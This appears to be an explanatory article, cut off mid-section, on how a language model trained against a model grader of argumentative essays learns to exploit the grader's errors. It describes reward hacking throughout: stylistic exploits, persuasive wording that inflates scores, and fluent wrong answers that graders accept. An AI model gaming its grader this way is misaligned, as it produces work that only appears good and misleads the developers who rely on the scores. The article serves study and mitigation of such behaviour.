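# Detecting and mitigating overfitting to model graders of argumentative writing

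## Training a writer of arguments against a model grader

Developers can train one language model to write arguments that get higher scores from a second language model, the grader. If the grader gives high scores to some kinds of bad argument, the writer can learn to produce more of them, and its scores rise while its arguments get no better. This failure is overfitting to the grader. It is a form of what machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, and an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

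Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that reasoning models made their rapid progress on tasks with verifiable feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program can provide this feedback by comparing a number with the correct one or running a piece of code. No program can check an essay on free will this way, and human experts read too slowly to mark every essay that a training run produces, so developers use model graders.

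### One training step

The model being trained is called the *writer*, or the policy in technical papers. Each training step begins with an essay prompt, such as "Does moral disagreement show that there are no moral facts?" The writer answers the prompt several times. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the answers differ in their examples, their structure and sometimes their conclusion. A second model, the *grader*, scores each essay using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria such as clarity, relevance and the handling of objections. In the basic set-up, the reward is this score alone, even if the grader also gives reasons.

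Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning, then compares the essays with one another. For each essay it computes an advantage:

advantage = (essay's score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four essays score 5, 6, 6 and 9 out of ten, their mean is 6.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The algorithm changes the writer's parameters slightly to make the word choices of the fourth essay more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every word of the fourth essay is reinforced equally, so a bad inference is reinforced as much as a good example. The process then repeats with new prompts, often thousands of times.

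A grader that gives every essay two marks too many does no harm, because the subtraction removes them. Only score differences between essays on the same prompt affect the writer's training. Small differences affect it as much as large ones, because scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.4 give the same four advantages as before. Once the writer's essays are about equally good, any slight, mistaken preference left in the grader therefore still affects training at full strength.

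Repeated updates make the writer differ from the model it started as. The usual measure of this difference is the *KL divergence*. For each essay the trained writer produces, divide-by-probability comparisons are made on a log scale: the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the trained writer's probability for the essay divided by the starting model's. It is measured in nats, and zero means that the two models give every essay the same probability.

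*Overfitting to the grader* is a rise in the grader's score without a corresponding rise on the *gold standard*, the best available measure of real quality. It is harder to say what the gold standard should be for arguments than for mathematics, where it can be a checkable answer.

### Validity, soundness and persuasiveness

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "Whatever causes pain is wrong; dentistry causes pain; so dentistry is wrong" is valid but unsound. Many philosophical arguments are not meant to be valid in this strict sense. They rely on analogy, thought experiments or appeals to the best explanation, so instead of checking their validity, we assess how strongly their premises support the conclusion.

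An argument is *persuasive* if it moves its readers towards its conclusion. Soundness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A *persuasive-but-unsound gain* is a rise in score that the writer gets by making an argument more convincing while its premises or inferences stay bad or get worse.

A model can also be good at persuading people without being equally good at judging arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) collected 51 debates, some between people and models and some between two models, and had both professional annotators and other models assess the transcripts. Of the people who debated a version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed a set of debating rules, 11% reported a change of mind, and annotators rated the models' arguments as good more often than the humans'. The models did worse as judges. Human annotators chose a winner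 consistent with their own marks for the individual arguments in 73% of cases, while the models did so in 55% on average. The paper's summary describes the models' agreement with humans as near chance, but this is too strong for the best case, GPT-4o, which reached a moderate 0.6 on two criteria, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small and the models are now old, so the study shows that the two skills can differ but gives little evidence of how much they differ in current models.

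Cooper and colleagues define a *conceptual* question as one where we have no accessible true answer and no agreed method for finding it, but where debate can still make progress. Whether people have free will and which moral theory is best are questions of this kind. The researchers therefore rate arguments instead of conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a given objection to it is central, or that it doesn't apply to the theory. This makes expert judgement usable as a gold standard. But when a grader and an expert disagree about a premise in ethics, nobody can settle the matter by checking, as they could with a mathematical proof. The expert may be the one who is wrong, which makes every measurement of overfitting in philosophy uncertain.

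### The Aunt Dahlia argument

Some cases are clear all the same. One of them concerns the claim, usually traced to David Hume, that no one can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. Cooper and colleagues include in their dataset an argument that purports to do just that, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
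2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its defender adds that both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true. If so, an "ought" follows from two statements of fact.

According to a short critique in the dataset, the argument is valid but does not bridge the is-ought gap, because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three of the dataset's authors and Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, rated this critique. All ratings run from 0 to 1.

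| What the rating measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality (does the critique attack something the argument depends on?) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Single issue (does it keep to one point?) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight (how much of it is beside the point?) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Strength (does the attack succeed?) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
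| Correctness (are its claims true?) | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The experts are right. Premise 1 mentions an "ought" without asserting one. It only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks morality is an illusion can accept it, just as an astronomer can accept that medieval scholars believed the sun circled the earth. That person has to object to premise 2 instead. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same three experts gave it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. A defender of the argument might reply that premise 2 only ascribes a truth-value, which leaves a little room for dispute about the good critique but none about the bad one.

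The bad critique still reads well. It opens with a concession, which suggests fairness, and attacks the central claim in two sentences. Its objection, that the premises already contain the conclusion, is a familiar kind that is often correct. The good critique opens with almost the same words and differs mainly in which premise it criticizes. The model and the experts agree exactly on everything a reader can judge from the writing alone (focus, clarity and economy), but they disagree about whether the objection is true.

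In its written reasoning for the rating, Opus 4 observed that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", which is enough to defeat the critique. It then claimed that the content of the belief gave the premise hidden normative content, called this a well-known fallacy, and scored the critique's strength at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues describe reaching a wrong conclusion after very little thought as fairly typical of the failures they saw. They list this case among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, so it illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how often the error occurs or whether newer models still make it.

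When such a grader scores a writer's critiques during training, a critique that blames the wrong premise earns 0.9. One that blames the right premise can earn little more, and may well earn less if it is worded more clumsily. Training then doesn't push the writer towards the truth, and may even push it away. An *exploit* is a feature of a text that the grader rewards although it adds no real quality. The formula "Grant the validity, then say that a premise already contains the conclusion" would be one. A grader's *false-positive rate* is the share of bad texts that it accepts as good. A low rate on ordinary texts is limited reassurance, because training favours whatever scores well and so makes the bad texts that the grader accepts more common.

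### How well model graders agree with human markers before training

Current models mark essays rather differently from people even before a writer is trained against them. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared human marks with those given by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. It measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The best method reached 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree with each other, and earlier studies of comparable material found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The strongest model's correlation with the Cambridge marks, 0.67,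 is within that range, while the figures at the other two universities are near its lower end or below it.

All three models compressed marks towards the middle, so a ten-point difference between two assignments in the human marks became about three points in the models' marks. On average, the models marked assignments that humans had marked below 50 nearly 12 points too high, and first-class work about 12 points too low. Measurable features of the prose, together with the university, explained 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11% in the human marks. More complex sentences raised the models' average mark but had no detectable effect on the human mark. Supplying the full, detailed rubric did not improve any model's accuracy and made Gemini's clearly worse.

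In GRPO, the bunching of scores towards the middle would do little harm by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again. But when Corsi and colleagues stretched the finished marks in a similar way, individual errors grew along with the real differences. For Claude, the average error was 7.6 points after stretching, compared with 6.7 after a correction that only shifted the marks.

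Other studies from 2026 mostly report similar results. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 bioscience essays. Their statistical model predicts a machine mark about 16 points too high for an essay that a human gave 50 and about 13 too low for one that a human gave 80, so the two essays would receive almost the same machine mark. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found relatively weak agreement between human raters and a range of GPT and Llama models on school and second-language essays. The models gave higher scores than human raters to short, underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer ones with small errors of grammar or spelling. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two older open models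 penalised informal or non-native phrasing most severely in essays, and much less in mathematics and programming, where the answer could be checked.

By contrast, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and always within the range of the human scores. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of 65 earlier studies, concludes that agreement depends heavily on context. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agreement figure from one setting will hold in another, and none of these settings is philosophy. Most of the students also had no reason to write for a machine, whereas a writer in training writes only for the grader. Agreement on student essays may therefore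 overstate how reliable the grader would be in training.

### Why new essay prompts do not expose the problem

Testing on held-out essay prompts may not reveal that a writer has overfitted to a model grader, because its scores can hold up very well on those prompts while its arguments are bad. Held-out testing is the standard check for overfitting in most of machine learning, where the term means that a model has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples.

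The grader's score for an essay is *s = q + e*, where *q* is the essay's real quality and *e* is the grader's error. Training raises the average of *s* without distinguishing a rise in *q* from a rise in *e*. If the writer has raised *e* through a habit that works on any topic, such as using complex sentences or conceding a point and then confidently alleging circularity, it will repeat the habit on new prompts, and the same grader will make the same error. Scores on the training prompts and new prompts will then match, but this shows only that the habit transfers.

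The findings of Corsi and colleagues make this likely, although they did not train a writer, so applying their findings to training is an inference. When they had each model mark the same 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed, which suggests the errors were systematic. Sentence complexity can also appear in an essay on any subject. However, the relationship between style and marks varied by university. Machine marks were more closely related to the prose than human marks were on 29 of 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan, but on only 14 at Nottingham. Part of a grader's error is therefore probably tied to particular assignments. New prompts would expose a writer that had learned to exploit that part, as they would expose one that had memorised whole essays.

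Exposing the rest requires a different scorer. One option is a *held-out judge*, a model that scores the writer's output but whose score is never used in the reward or to choose which checkpoint (saved version of the writer) to keep. Another is a *critic*, a model that searches a text for flaws and reports them to a grader or a person. The most direct option is to have experts read the essays.

### Detecting, reducing and delaying

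Such checks can detect exploitation, reduce it, or only delay it. A check *detects* exploitation if its results reveal unsound gains. Detection alone doesn't change the writer, since a held-out judge may show a widening gap while training continues as before. The other two effects depend on the *onset*, the point in training at which exploitation first passes a set threshold, and the *plateau*, the level at which it finally settles. A check *reduces* exploitation if it lowers the plateau, and *only delays* it if it makes the onset later without changing the plateau.

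In a hypothetical training run without any check, an exploit appears in 10% of essays by step 300 and settles at 60%. With check A, it still reaches 10% at step 300 but settles at 20%. With check B, it doesn't reach 10% until step 900, then climbs to 60%. Check A reduces the exploit, while check B only delays it. But a researcher who ends both experiments at step 800 will see the exploit in about 20% of essays under A and less than 10% under B, and may well recommend B. That would be good advice for a developer who also stops at step 800, but bad advice for anyone who trains longer. Researchers can't tell whether a check reduces an exploit or only delays it if they end the experiment before the exploit levels off.

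## How training finds the arguments a grader overrates

Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, but a mistake like this affects training only if the writer produces such critiques, because GRPO compares essays that the writer has written. A bad habit of the writer's also won't spread if the grader marks it down every time.

When both happen, each update makes the exploit slightly more probable, so the next batch contains a few more copies, which earn more rewards, which reinforce it further. This doesn't require the writer to have any knowledge of the grader or any intent to deceive it.

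### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number, which they call exposure:

exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate

*Propensity* is the share of the starting writer's outputs that show a given pattern. The false-positive rate here is measured only on outputs with that pattern. Multiplying propensity by this rate and by the number of outputs per step gives the expected number of rewarded outputs with the pattern per step at the start of training.

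Suppose each training step has 256 samples. The writer produces pattern A in 2% of them, and the grader accepts it 61% of the time, so an average of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 copies are rewarded per step. The writer produces pattern B in only 1% of samples, but the grader accepts it 90% of the time, so an average of 2.3 copies are rewarded. Training therefore reinforces A more often at first, although someone who tested only the grader would worry more about B.

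Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The writer was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the graders compared its answers with a reference answer. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty answer that such graders sometimes accept, such as a claim to be correct with no working. The writer produced them on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers seeded them by replacing some of its fine-tuning examples with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting models, so that the same pattern was rare in one model and common in another while the grader stayed the same. This tests whether propensity matters causally, but not how such patterns arise naturally.

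The writer exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. Because the patterns made up such a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues added six runs in which just two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher propensity or the higher false-positive rate. The predictions they recorded before training, based on exposure, were right in all six runs.

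The false-positive rate alone is better at predicting which patterns a writer exploits at all than which it exploits first. In the 24 runs with the four main graders, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in about 94%. Knowing how often the writer produces a pattern mainly helps to predict which one it exploits first, and when. The number of steps before onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps.

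A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how often the writer learned to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues included a grader that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, and the model it was made from. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on the writer's ordinary answers (0.98 against 0.93), but the writer exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one.

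### Hard prompts, takeovers and patches

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts, even though some patterns also had high exposure on easy problems. GRPO's formula may explain this. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight and gives each a reward of 1, both get an advantage of +1.73. If it accepts six out of eight, each gets only +0.58. An accepted exploit therefore changes the writer much more when its honest attempts mostly fail. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

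Essay prompts probably differ in the same way. A writer can summarise a well-known argument competently in most attempts, but it will rarely find a good new objection to one. When the prompt asks for a new objection, an essay that only appears to contain a good one may be compared with few essays in its group that actually do.

Exposure describes only the start of training, and the exploit that spreads first may not last. In GRPO, a pattern becomes more common only if the grader accepts it more often than the average answer in the group. Early in the example above, the grader might accept 22% of all answers, so A and B both spread, and A gains more because it is more common. Once A fills most of each group, average acceptance approaches 61% and A loses its advantage. B is still accepted 90% of the time, so it will take over if the writer still produces it sometimes.

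Lyu and colleagues observed this in two-pattern runs with very similar acceptance rates. In one run, the 61% pattern took hold at step 50 and the 90% pattern at step 70, and by step 300 the 90% pattern had replaced the other. In another run with the same two patterns, the 90% pattern disappeared from the writer's outputs before it could take over, and the 61% pattern stayed. A developer who looks at the outputs early in training may therefore see a different exploit from the one that dominates later.

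Blocking a single exploit did little to stop the writer from exploiting the grader. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the writer had exploited first, the writer switched to another pattern, which it began exploiting 10 steps later than the original onset in one run and 20 steps later in the other. When they instead blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the writer exploited the same pattern as before. In one of the four runs, exposure predicted the wrong replacement because the grader accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the average answer.

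### Exploits that accompany good writing

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to philosophical prose than mathematics problems are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to give health advice, with a model grading its answers against rubrics. They also planted a bias by having a second model check each answer for one feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, and add 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. They recorded this bonus separately, so they could see when the reward was rising because of the bonus and not the rubric score.

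In six of eight settings, the writer began exploiting the planted bias between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks for the writer to discover them, which would mean a propensity near zero.

Features more strongly associated with good answers tended to have earlier onsets. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is less common. Self-praise in the instruction-following task had a ratio of 0.53 and an onset at step 478, while the feature with the earliest onset, step 68, had a ratio of 1.02. A plausible explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever accompanies them, so the feature becomes more common before the writer starts to exploit it. With six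 runs, this is only suggestive, and the feature with the highest ratio, 1.09, didn't have its onset until step 116.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for argumentative writing. Good critics often concede one point before objecting to another and say exactly which premise they reject. A writer rewarded for good critiques will learn these habits along with the substance, and a grader that responds to the habits will also reward them in bad critiques.

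Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered the health model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. However, the planted bonus was large and depended on one simple feature. A real grader's biases are usually weaker and more mixed, so when exploitation began in these experiments can't be used to predict when a model trained to write essays would start to exploit a real grader.

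### How soon and how far

Exposure helps predict when exploitation begins, but a developer also needs to know how far it will go. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) measured the onset and plateau of exploitation separately. He used GRPO to train two small writers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Like a model that grades essays, the graders had no reference answer, though they saw both the problem and the solution.

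Before training, Wang measured how well each grader could tell right answers from wrong ones, using the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During training, he tracked how much the false-positive rate had risen as a share of how much it could rise:

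fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) ÷ (1 − initial rate)

The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the grader accepts every wrong answer. The onset below is the step at which this fraction first stayed at or above 0.3, and the plateau is its average over steps 101 to 150. These are the results for the larger writer, which solved 61% of the held-out problems before training:

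| Grader | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau | Writer's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |

The onset and the plateau can rank two graders differently, as they did for the hypothetical checks A and B. Exploitation of the Llama grader began about a dozen steps later than exploitation of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader but settled at a higher level. The Llama figures come from only two runs and the Qwen figures from four, so this pair illustrates how the two rankings can differ but doesn't support a conclusion about these models.

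Across the 12 writer-grader pairings, those with a higher AUC tended to have a lower plateau. The rank correlation (Spearman's, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between AUC and onset was 0.51, but its interval included zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that better graders delay exploitation. Both intervals are also too narrow, because the pairings share writers and graders. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the grader's own skill from the effect of its lead over the writer. Graders of similar size had very different plateaus. With the smaller writer, three graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different model families, had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

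Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned grader was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit, which seems to contradict this correlation. A likely reason is that the two experiments involved different kinds of exploit. Wang's writers learned to produce more of the wrong solutions they had been writing from the start, and the AUC measures how well a grader recognises those. The patterns that exploited Lyu and colleagues' grader were almost absent from the writer's ordinary answers, so a test on ordinary answers could not show how the grader would score those patterns. For the same reason, an AUC measured on student essays would be weak evidence of how a grader would score essays by a writer that has learned to argue in ways students rarely do.

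### Fluent errors

In Wang's experiment, the graders accepted more and more of the writers' answers to held-out problems while the answers got no more accurate. The 3-billion Qwen grader, for example, accepted 57% of the smaller writer's answers at the start and 91% at step 150, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. To find out whether the graders were responsible, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger writer's accuracy then rose by about five points, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the graders. The smaller writer made no detectable gain even with the new reward, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the graders.

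Wang and a language-model agent read 220 of the accepted answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. Nearly all were fluent and confident. The first error was a wrong plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation) in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. One solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader scored it at 0.82. The accepted wrong answers were mostly shorter than the rejected ones, so the writers had not simply learned to pad their answers.

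A philosophical essay can fail in the same way if it explains a position fairly and draws the right distinctions, but rests its conclusion on one inference that doesn't hold. A bad inference in ethics is harder to recognise than a wrong sum, so graders that miss wrong sums probably don't catch bad inferences reliably either.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same divergence with a different training method. Qwen3-4B, an open model, answered mathematics problems and judged its own answers without a reference answer. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Otherwise identical training based on exact matches with the correct answer produced no such inflation. Zhou argues that a grader without a reference answer can only score how plausible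 an answer looks, so training improves plausibility.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning at length. When it could, it solved 84% of the problems, and the gap between the accepted share and the correct share was only 9 points. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a grader can wrongly accept only those. If nearly all of a writer's arguments are sound, a grader can therefore wrongly accept only a few of them. Nobody knows reliably what share of current models' philosophical arguments are sound, and it surely depends on the prompt.

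Chance also affects whether inflation appears. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma, a model family from Google, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, though only the random seed differed. So a single training run without inflation is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

Selection by a flawed grader can produce this divergence without any training. In another experiment, Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then picked one that the same model judged correct. With a single program per problem, the judged success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the real one. Choosing from 16 widened the gap to 59 points, while the share of programs that actually worked hardly changed (27% and 29%).

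### Essays and persuasive wording

The evidence closest to argumentative writing also comes from an experiment without training. In Pan, He and colleagues (2024), *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays. One copy of the model scored an essay against a rubric and commented on it, another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human ones, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, detail, and style. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which the model's scores and the readers' scores both kept rising.

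Much of the inflation in GPT-3.5's scores seems to have come from the conversation the judge and the author shared, rather than from revisions that catered to fixed preferences people don't have. As a control, a third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each draft without seeing the earlier ones, and its scores stayed close to the human readers'. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also lost statistical significance when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but in that case the third copy should have overrated the essays too.

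A grader in training normally reads each essay on its own, so this cause would usually be absent. The contrast between the criteria is more relevant, because people and the model could agree about commas but disagree about depth, which matters more in philosophy. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its later drafts rose. Both models are now old, and personal essays aren't arguments, so the study shows that scores for prose can diverge from human judgement under repeated revision, but not how large the divergence would be today.

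Persuasive wording is a more direct test, because it should not affect the score of a mathematical solution. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to solutions that contained errors, without changing the mathematics. All 14 models they tested as graders gave higher scores to some of the altered solutions, with average rises of up to 8%. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the graders only partly reduced the effect.

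Many of the rises were only about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 5, but GRPO can magnify them when the writer's essays are about equally good, because it divides by the standard deviation of the essays' scores. Hwang and colleagues inserted the persuasive sentences themselves instead of training a writer, so they measured how graders respond to persuasion, but not how often a writer would produce it.

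People have long looked for such weaknesses on purpose. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, studied how an automated essay scorer from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) could go wrong if it were the only marker in an important exam. Their later chapter, *Stumping e-rater* (2014), reports that newer versions flag suspicious essays as a result. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that produced incoherent essays with the features such scorers counted, and several scorers gave them high marks. ETS researchers then reported a way to flag these essays too. These older scorers relied on measurable stand-ins for good writing, and a modern language model would recognise gibberish much more easily. The human attacks also differed from training because a person can submit any text, however unnatural, whereas training can only reinforce what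 the writer already sometimes produces.

### From mathematics to philosophical essays

The selection process works the same way in philosophy as in mathematics, but the sizes of the two factors in exposure change, and so does how well anyone can measure them.

Propensity is probably much higher in argumentative writing. Lyu and colleagues had to seed their patterns because the writer produced them only about once in 9,000 responses, but language models already concede points gracefully, allege circularity, and present disputed premises as widely accepted. If a writer makes a certain kind of weak objection in 10% of its critiques, and the grader overrates it in 30% of those cases, the exposure at 256 samples a step is 7.7. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold. That threshold comes from one small model and from answers that a grader either accepts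 or rejects, so it can't simply be applied to essays. Still, exploits in essays may not need a rare accident to start spreading.

The false-positive rate is harder to measure. An essay grader usually gives a mark rather than a verdict, so the relevant quantity is how far it scores a bad essay above the others in its group. Someone also has to decide which essays are bad, whereas Lyu and colleagues could test each pattern on 471 problems and know that every acceptance was a mistake. The objection that a premise already contains the conclusion is a mistake against the Aunt Dahlia argument but a good point against many others, so no rule can detect it as an exploit from its wording. People have to judge it case by case to establish its false-positive rate.

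One remedy that works well in mathematics also works less well for argumentative writing. Zhou found that a grader became much harder to fool if it had to write down its own answer before using the writer's. Its false-positive rate was 72% when the instructions told it to recompute the answer, and 1% when it had to write one down first. This works because two correct answers to an arithmetic problem match, but two good essays on free will can reach opposite conclusions, and two good critiques of one argument can attack different premises. A grader could still write down its own view of where an argument fails before reading a critique, but someone would have to judge whether the two agree. The grader's view may also be wrong, as Opus 4's was about premise 1.

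The graders in these experiments were also mostly small. Wang's graders had at most 8 billion parameters and answered with a single word, without reasoning first. Better graders do remove some exploits. For example, Lyu and colleagues tested one model from 2026 that accepted each of their 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. But those patterns were empty answers, which a careful reader rejects at a glance. A grader's ability to reject them is little evidence that it would catch one bad inference in a fluent argument.

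## Judges kept out of the reward

A grader repeats its mistakes on new essays, so a developer can look for those mistakes by giving the same essays to a held-out judge.

### Comparing two curves

Before training, the developer sets aside some essay prompts. At regular intervals during training, the developer saves a checkpoint of the writer and has each one answer these prompts with the same sampling settings. The grader and the held-out judge score every essay using the same rubric, and the developer plots both average scores against the training step. The judge should come from a different model family than the grader, because related models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

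Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Rubric Dropout* while training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to give medical advice. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical prompts. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, which is why developers often keep the better model for occasional checks. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

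The formula *s = q + e* shows what such a gap measures. Both models score the same essays, so the essays' real quality *q* cancels out:

gap = (q + e of the grader) − (q + e of the judge) = e of the grader − e of the judge

The gap therefore measures only the difference between two errors. Its size at one checkpoint means little, since one model may be stricter than the other, and Yang and colleagues interpret only the changes. If the gap widens during training, the grader's error has grown more than the judge's. If the judge is also more reliable than the grader, the writer is probably exploiting the grader.

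This reasoning assumes that both models use the scale in the same way, but Corsi and colleagues' essay graders compressed human marks towards the middle by different amounts. Suppose the essays really improve by ten points, and the judge's score rises by three while the grader's rises by eight. The gap widens by five points although the writer has exploited nothing. But a difference in scale can't make the judge's score fall while the grader's rises, so a fall is much better evidence of exploitation than a gap that widens while both scores rise.

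Even a fall in the judge's score doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because the judge's errors may change as the writer changes. The judge might, for example, start to underrate good answers because they use a new format. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. This supports their view that the answers had become worse.

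If no gap opens between the two curves, the result is harder to interpret. Both errors may have stayed small, or they may have grown together because the grader and the judge overrate the same bad essays.

Even when both scores rise for good reasons, the writer may have improved less than it seems. Wang trained writers on school mathematics and tested the larger one after 50 training steps with one of the graders. Its accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points when it sampled answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, well within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next word. Mostly, it now gave the answers it already favoured more consistently. Early gains in essay scores could have the same cause.

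### A panel of judges in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three judges and tried to separate two reasons why scores can rise when answers haven't improved. The grader may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the grader considered met. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, in the other. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the same answers, so any difference between the grader's score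 and the panel's came from how the models applied the rubric.

To measure how much of the writer's apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the grader considered met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

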